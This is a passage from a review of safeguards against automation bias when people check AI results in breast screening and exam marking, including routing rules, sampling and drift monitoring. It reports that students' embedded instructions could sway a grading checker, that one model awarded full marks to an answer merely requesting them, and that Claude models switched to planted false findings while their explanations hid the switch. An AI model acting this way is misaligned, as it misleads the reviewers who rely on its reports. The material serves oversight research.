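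| Session | Missed cancers, when the AI wrongly cleared the X-ray | False alarms, when the AI wrongly flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Radiologists told that the AI result would be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Radiologists told that it would stay on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| On file, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Most of the harm came from simply seeing a wrong result. Telling radiologists that the result would stay on file made them somewhat more likely to follow a wrong flag, as one would expect if they feared having to explain why they had overruled it. With only six radiologists and eight false flags, this small difference of 5.5 percentage points amounts to fewer than three of 48 decisions. The box appeared to reduce missed cancers, but that result is even less certain because the AI wrongly cleared only four X-rays that showed cancer.

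A hospital could respond by deleting the software's output, but injured patients would then lose evidence and the hospital could no longer check whether the software was getting worse. Elnaeem recommends recording how AI contributed to each examination and auditing the results. Gaube and colleagues cite software that records diagnoses for audit as an example of an oversight tool. Recording the radiologist's first reading alongside the AI result might be a good compromise, because it would show that the radiologist had formed an independent view. Mock jurors were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI result, but nobody has tested whether such a record makes radiologists defer less.

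### Training and warnings

A short lesson about AI's weaknesses may make people more sceptical without making them better at spotting mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had high-school students solve maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

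More specific training has had some success. In Skitka's experiment with students working alone or in pairs, those taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors, but no fewer omission errors. Someone who has been warned can remember to question an instruction on the screen, but still won't know from the warning where to look when the screen shows nothing.

These participants were students, and the lessons were short. Doctors or examiners might gain more from practising on the mistakes their own software tends to make. Examiners reviewing New Zealand's automated scores, for instance, could practise on excellent essays the model had marked down. There is no good evidence yet on whether such training works or how long its effects last.

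### Planted errors

An organisation can plant mistakes among a program's normal outputs to counter the trust that reviewers develop after a long run of correct ones. It can also use them to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Exam boards similarly seed examiners' queues, and airports add fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether seeing an automated aid make errors during training makes people more careful. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

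Planted errors could be particularly useful in screening because the software misses so few cancers, about three a year in the earlier example of a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms. Planting one such case in every 200 would add 25 a year, enough for regular feedback but only a rough measure of performance. If a radiologist caught 14 of 20 planted cases, for example, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%.

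Someone would have to remove every planted error before it reached a patient or student, and reviewers would spend time on made-up cases. Too many planted errors could also make reviewers distrust correct outputs or recall more healthy women. The errors would need to be as hard to spot as the software's real ones. No published trial has tested whether planted errors make doctors or teachers better at reviewing AI in their daily work.

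### Who took part in the tests

In the table, "laypeople" means students and members of the public. The last column covers any tests with teachers or examiners.

| Safeguard | Field tested | Effect | Cost | Tests with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Laypeople; veterinary radiology | Less deference to wrong outputs | More rejection of correct outputs; could remove time savings in marking | Only with other examiners' marks, not AI marks |
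| Alert after a normal reading | Radiology only | 204 breast cancers diagnosed after accepted alerts; 15 overlooked liver cancers found in a similar check | Some false alarms; extra reading time; possible overdiagnosis | Never |
| Confidence scores | Laypeople; radiology | No clear protection against wrong outputs | Reviewers may misjudge middling scores | Never |
| Heat maps and highlighting | Doctors reading chest X-rays | More acceptance of correct advice, but no clear protection against wrong advice | Faster acceptance, even of wrong advice | Never |
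| Explanations | Laypeople only | Help when they make checking easier | Can increase trust in wrong outputs | Trial planned, no results yet |
| Withholding uncertain outputs | Hospital clinicians | Recovers most of the accuracy lost to wrong outputs | More missed diagnoses and treatments than with no AI | Never |
| Keeping the output on file | Radiology only, six readers | Slightly more false alarms | Deleting it instead would destroy evidence | Never |
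| Training and warnings | Laypeople only | Fewer commission errors in one experiment, no significant benefit in another | More rejection of correct suggestions | Never |
| Planted errors | Laypeople only, during training | More thorough checking | Staff time; possible distrust of correct outputs | Only to check examiners' own marking |

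## Safeguards that choose which cases people check

Changing what reviewers see doesn't help with cases that no one reviews. An exam authority with tens of thousands of scripts, or a clinic that lets software clear some scans, needs a rule for deciding which ones a person checks. There are three main ways to choose, and each misses a different kind of error.

| How the rule picks cases | Example | What it misses |
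|---|---|---|
| By uncertainty | Scripts on which the program's confidence is low | Errors made with high confidence |
| By consequence | Scripts close to the pass mark | Errors far from the pass mark |
| At random | One script in ten | Rare faults that happen to fall outside the sample |

If the program gives a wrong mark with high confidence, and that mark is far from the pass mark, only random sampling could catch the error.

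### Routing by uncertainty

Essay-scoring companies have sent doubtful cases to people for years. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) gives two examples. E-rater gives no score if an essay looks unscorable, and a second person reads the essay if E-rater's score is far from the first person's. The Intelligent Essay Assessor passes an essay to a person when its confidence is low.

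A newer system for short exam answers shows how much this can achieve. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027), in *CHiLLER*, tested it on a data mining exam at master's level. The teacher marks some of the answers by hand, and the model learns from them. For each remaining answer, it works out how likely each possible mark is:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell(y)/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\ell(y')/T}}$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the model's raw score for the mark $y$. The researchers choose $T$ so that the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and a higher $T$ makes it less confident. The system awards the most likely mark and uses that mark's probability as its confidence. In one example it gave an answer 1 out of 3 with a confidence of 0.34. That was below the threshold of 0.50, so the answer went to the teacher.

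The researchers tried several thresholds on 180 answers. They counted a mark as a large error if it differed from the teacher's by at least two marks.

| Confidence threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Large errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 | 1 |

At 0.50, the teacher would see 29 answers (16.1%), including 9 of the 12 large errors (75%). A random sample of 29 answers would contain only about two of those errors. Because there were only 12 large errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 95%.

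These results show which answers the system would send to a teacher, but not whether the teacher would correct them, because Raikote and colleagues replayed an exam that teachers had already marked. In real use, the teacher would see the program's mark beside the answer and might anchor on it. The system would also have saved less work than the results suggest, because it needed the teacher's marks on 796 of the exam's 976 answers for training and tuning. Including the 29 answers it sent back, the teacher would have marked 85% of the exam by hand. That share would probably be lower in a bigger exam.

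Software can make errors with high confidence, and people may not be asked to check them. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), low confidence was a useful warning on one exam, where the AI's marks differed from the official ones by an average of 6.0% when its confidence was high and 17.0% when it was medium or low. But on another exam with 1,898 question parts, accepting every high-confidence mark without a review flag would have released 1,724 marks, of which 87 (5%) were more than one point away from the official mark.

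Some measures of confidence are nearly useless for choosing which cases people should check. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), researchers asked three language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 each time they marked an assignment. Claude's ratings averaged 60, GPT's 77 and Gemini's 88, and each model gave nearly the same rating every time. Claude's ratings were unrelated to its errors. GPT's and Gemini's ratings were slightly higher when their marks were further from the human mark.

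Another approach is to have the AI mark the same work several times and send it to a person if the marks vary. *What a difference two years make* (2026) describes a 2024 study of a handwritten physics exam that used this rule and accepted 212 of 252 papers. But if the software misread the handwriting in the same way each time, it could repeat the same wrong mark, and the rule would accept it.

Students might also exploit a confidence rule. In a test by Raikote and colleagues, a version of their model with too little training on the exam gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that was simply a request for full marks. A rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person would have released that mark unchecked.

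### New Zealand's scheme in 2026

For the national writing test in May 2026, NZQA combined routing by uncertainty with routing by consequence. Dong and Darr describe three groups of scripts that went to human markers:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as low-confidence or a safety concern | 5,500 |
| Very low or very high scores from the software | Up to 1,000 |
| Close to the cut score (the pass mark) | 10,000 |
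| Total | 16,500, or about 30% of all scripts |

The markers worked blind, without seeing the software's scores. That left about 38,500 scripts that only software had scored.

Most human checking goes to results near the pass boundary, where a small error can change a pass into a fail. In 2025, NZQA had people check responses within 1.5 points of the boundary, according to its reply to an official information request (NZQA, 2025). NZQA also said that automated scoring tends to be less accurate near the boundary. That year, 43 experienced markers blind-marked 20,128 students' responses, more than 36% of the total. NZQA's chief executive told the public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), that the human mark would prevail if it differed from the automated one.

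The low-confidence flag may cover fewer cases than its name suggests. Dong and Darr write that the flag depends on a language model that checks the answers, separately from the model that scores them. According to ClearPoint, the checking model is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it looks for off-topic answers and signs of harmful intent. An ordinary essay that is hard for the scoring model to grade might therefore not be flagged.

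It is also unclear how many off-topic answers the check misses. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) reports that an earlier version had 100% precision on 1,000 samples, which means every answer it flagged as off topic was off topic. Precision doesn't count missed answers, so a check that flagged one off-topic answer and missed fifty others would also have 100% precision.

Dong and Darr recommend a broader validity check because they could not tell whether the current one would detect a student copying out the question or the marking criteria. Such a response would be on topic but not a valid piece of writing. They also found that about a quarter of the responses in this group in late 2025 (1,360) were blank. Software could filter those out and leave markers more time for real writing.

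Dong and Darr also warn that students might add instructions to their essays to manipulate the flag, though they think students are unlikely to know how the check works. In 2025, NZQA said that such instructions did not affect its scoring model, because the model had learned from human scores. That may be true of the scoring model, but the checking model is a general language model, which can follow instructions. A student could try to avoid a flag or, if they thought a person would be more generous, try to get one.

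NZQA uses the software's own scores to select the group with extreme scores, so the group misses some of the best scripts. The software often gives a 3 to work that deserves a 4, which can leave an excellent script below the threshold. Dong and Darr suggest lowering the threshold for high scores from 30 to 28 out of 32 to include more of these scripts. The students would pass anyway, but their scripts still matter because NZQA also uses the human marks to retrain the model.

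### Errors far from the pass mark

In New Zealand, students only find out whether they have passed, so a small error on a very strong or very weak script rarely changes a result. A large error can fail a student who should have passed comfortably. It can also put the script so far below the pass mark that nobody checks it.

This has happened in practice. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, found six essays from early 2025 on which the model and the human marker differed by more than two points. Part of the text had gone missing before it reached the model, so the fault was not in the scoring itself. The model was on trial at the time, so its scores did not decide these students' results.

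Dong and colleagues could find these six only because people had marked them, and people had mainly marked scripts near the pass mark. A strong essay that had lost most of its text and scored very low might not have been in the data. NZQA expects its newer checks to catch missing text, but an essay that stops halfway can still be on topic.

Human marking can't catch every fault in the data either. ClearPoint found that in 2025 NZQA rebuilt students' final answers from copies saved every 30 seconds to five minutes, instead of receiving them directly, and that nothing showed for certain which copy was final. If NZQA picked the wrong copy, the software and the human marker would both score the wrong text, and their scores might match exactly.

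Dong and Darr want NZQA to add 500 to 1,000 random scripts, partly because a random sample would cover scripts that the other rules leave out. A sample of 1,000 would estimate a typical agreement rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. It would be much weaker at finding rare faults, because even if the sample contained no serious errors, there could plausibly be up to about 165 among all 55,000 scripts.

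Dong and Darr add that two people could mark each script in the sample, which would show how often human markers agree on the same work. Software and people agreed on who had passed in 80% of cases. In 2025, NZQA compared that figure with human agreement rates of 87% and 75%, but those rates came from other kinds of assessment.

### Giving up blind marking near the pass mark

Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could have people mark fewer of the scripts near the pass mark, because the software and the markers agree so closely. Alternatively, people could review the software's scores for these scripts instead of marking them blind.

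Reviewing the software's score might be faster than marking blind, and the final marks might be no worse. In Ofqual's trial, examiners who reviewed an earlier mark came closer to the estimated true mark than a single examiner working blind. But NZQA would lose its evidence of what marks people give when they have not seen the software's score.

Suppose the software gives an essay 10 and a marker working alone would give it 12. With blind marking, NZQA records the two-point gap. A marker who saw the 10 first might give 11, or leave it at 10, and the gap would shrink or disappear. The agreement rate would rise without any improvement in the software. English examiners re-marking Classical Greek scripts matched the original mark three times as often when they could see it.

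Blind marks made it possible to discover that the model scores slightly low and gives too few 4s, and that some essays had lost part of their text. Reviewers who saw the model's scores might have corrected some of these errors, but they would probably have left more in place, and NZQA could not have known how many.

The change could also affect future versions of the model, because NZQA retrains it on human marks. If those marks have moved towards the software's scores, the next version will learn some of the current version's scoring patterns as if they were the markers' own.

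NZQA could test the change before adopting it fully. It could randomly choose 2,000 of the 10,000 scripts near the pass mark for blind marking and have people review the software's scores on the rest. If blind marking changed the result for 6% of students and reviewing changed it for only 2%, the reviewers would probably be deferring to the software. NZQA would then have to decide whether the time saved was worth it.

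### What a 10% sample catches

In Massachusetts, people re-score a random 10% of the computer-scored essays in grades 3 to 8, a check that the state's education department (DESE) calls a read-behind. In grade 10, a person and the computer both score every essay.

If each essay has a chance $r$ of being in the sample, and a fault affects $n$ essays, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

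$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With a 10% sample, this gives:

| Essays affected | Average number in the sample | Chance that the sample misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 29 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 1,400 | 140 | Practically zero |

The last row shows a fault the size of the 2025 scoring fault. If a random 10% of all the essays had gone to a human scorer, the sample would have included about 140 of the wrongly scored ones. If a fault had affected only ten essays, there would have been about a one in three chance that the sample included none of them.

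Even when the sample includes a faulty essay, somebody has to notice that the two scores are far apart, work out why, and find the other 1,260 or so faulty essays before the results go out. In Massachusetts, a teacher reported the problem. A human scorer who sees the computer's zero before scoring the essay may also look for reasons to justify it.

Full double scoring in grade 10 removes the sampling problem, since every essay the computer scores wrongly also has a human score. It costs far more, because people have to read every essay. The state also has two people score every written answer in high school mathematics and science.

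### How an average hides a fault

Even a large fault may hardly change the average agreement rate. If people re-score a sample of 75,000 essays, they might normally match the computer exactly on 70% of them. If 140 of those essays have faulty scores and none match, agreement falls to about 69.9%, a drop too small to prompt an investigation. When a fault affects only ten essays, the sample would include one of them on average, which would change the figure by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

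Agreement to within one point can be just as misleading. The 1,400 faulty essays made up 0.19% of the Massachusetts total. If all had been wrong by two points or more, and every other score had been within one point, agreement within one point would still have been 99.8%. New Zealand's model also averaged 99.8% across the four criteria.

A better check is to examine every large disagreement in the sample individually. If the software gives zero to an essay that a person thinks deserves 6 out of 7, that is unusual enough to investigate even if it happens only once. Dong and Darr recommend this for the rare large gaps in New Zealand, especially those the software had not flagged. They found 19 scores that differed from the human marker's by three or four points on a single criterion.

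It also helps to break the figures down by question, school and batch, because a cluster of errors, such as ten zeros in one class, is easier to distinguish from ordinary disagreement than ten errors spread across a state.

### Blind double reading and arbitration

In breast screening, the equivalent of full double scoring is to have two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing each other's opinion. In the Norwegian study, nearly a quarter of the cancers found at screening had looked normal to one of the two radiologists.

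A second reading catches fewer missed cancers than one might expect, because radiologists tend to miss the same difficult tumours. Based on the Norwegian figures, both readers would have missed only about 50 cancers if their misses had been unrelated. But if 20–25% of the 735 interval cancers that both had scored as normal were visible in hindsight, as in earlier studies, both readers missed about 150 to 180 visible cancers.

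Replacing one radiologist with software could help if the software misses different tumours. The check is independent only if the remaining radiologist gives an opinion before seeing the software's. That would require a change in places such as Britain, where the second reader can look up the first reader's opinion.

Sending disagreements to an arbiter or a consensus meeting makes good use of a senior radiologist's time, because these cases are much more likely to involve cancer than the average mammogram. At the Northern Ireland unit, about 1 in 20 of these cases involved cancer.

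Arbitration can also go wrong. In Norway, consensus meetings dismissed the cases of 117 women who later had interval cancers. If one of the two opinions comes from software, the arbiter may defer to it, or dismiss it too readily. A clinic could reduce both risks by not telling the arbiter which opinion was the software's. Arbitration can't catch a cancer that both readings missed, because the case never reaches the arbiter.

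### Cancers diagnosed later

A screening programme cannot identify the cancers that every reader missed until doctors diagnose them and staff go back to the earlier images. In an audit of interval cancers, reviewers can check whether the tumour was visible, whether the software flagged it and what the radiologist did.

| Earlier mammogram | What the audit suggests |
|---|---|
| Tumour not visible | Probably nobody's error |
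| Visible, software flagged it, radiologist dismissed it | Possible under-reliance |
| Visible, software did not flag it, radiologist missed it | Possible omission error |
| Visible, software cleared it and nobody looked | Error in the software or the routing rule |

The third row doesn't prove that the radiologist deferred, and hindsight makes tumours look more obvious than they were. A fairer audit would mix the old mammograms with normal ones and give them to radiologists who don't know which women developed cancer.

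Such audits are slow because an interval cancer may take two or three years to appear. They also work only if the clinic has kept the images, the software's output, the version and threshold in use, and the radiologist's first opinion.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual change in how well software performs, for example after a clinic buys new X-ray machines or its patients change. Gaube and colleagues separate catching drift from correcting individual outputs. In their framework, a radiologist who corrects an AI report for one patient provides real-time oversight. Someone who tracks results across many patients, and has the software retrained if the results get worse, provides systemic oversight. Compliance staff can also use patients' reports to require retraining.

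Clinics can quickly spot a change in the share of scans that the software flags, but a change in how many cancers it misses is much harder to see. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, 60 of whom have cancer. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, it would miss an average of nine cancers a year instead of six. But even if sensitivity stayed at 90%, it would miss nine or more in about one year in seven by chance. To detect the drop, the clinic would need several years of data, or data from other clinics using the same software.

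The software can get worse without changing its flag rate if it starts to flag the wrong women, so a steady rate is not enough evidence that the software is still safe.

Marking has the same problem. According to ClearPoint, NZQA was not monitoring for drift in late 2025. By August 2026, NZQA had documented a process for detecting drift and had begun its own fairness analysis. But ClearPoint found that it had not yet set thresholds for how large a difference between groups of students would be a concern. Without a threshold set in advance, people can easily explain away each small change.

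### Using one AI to check another

A second AI could cheaply check every case, which would avoid the gaps that sampling leaves. But AI systems can defer too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested this with four of Anthropic's Claude models and 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then received a false finding that contradicted the correct answer, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence quoting a radiologist.

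The table shows how often a model that had been right switched to the wrong answer.

| Model | False finding from a tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The newer models resisted the tool much better, but not always through good judgement. In seven of its 15 cases, Sonnet 5 didn't consult the tool, so it didn't receive the false finding. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, which suggests that it made little use of the tool's output.

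The models' written reasons gave almost no sign of the switch. On one image, Opus 5 first described the normal domed shape of the patient's diaphragm. After reading the false finding, it reported that the dome was gone and that it agreed with the radiologist. A person checking only the second explanation would think the model had examined the image and confirmed the finding.

This was a small pilot, and something other than the radiologist's name may explain the difference. The models received the tool's false finding as data they had requested, but the radiologist's as ordinary text in the conversation, which they may have treated as coming from the user. An instruction to check the tool's findings against the image seemed to help the three weaker models, but there were too few cases to be sure.

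The results are still a good reason not to show a checking model the answer it is checking. A hospital could have the second AI read the scan independently and then compare the two answers, as it would with two radiologists. An exam board could do the same with essays. Even then, two models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so people would also need to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree.
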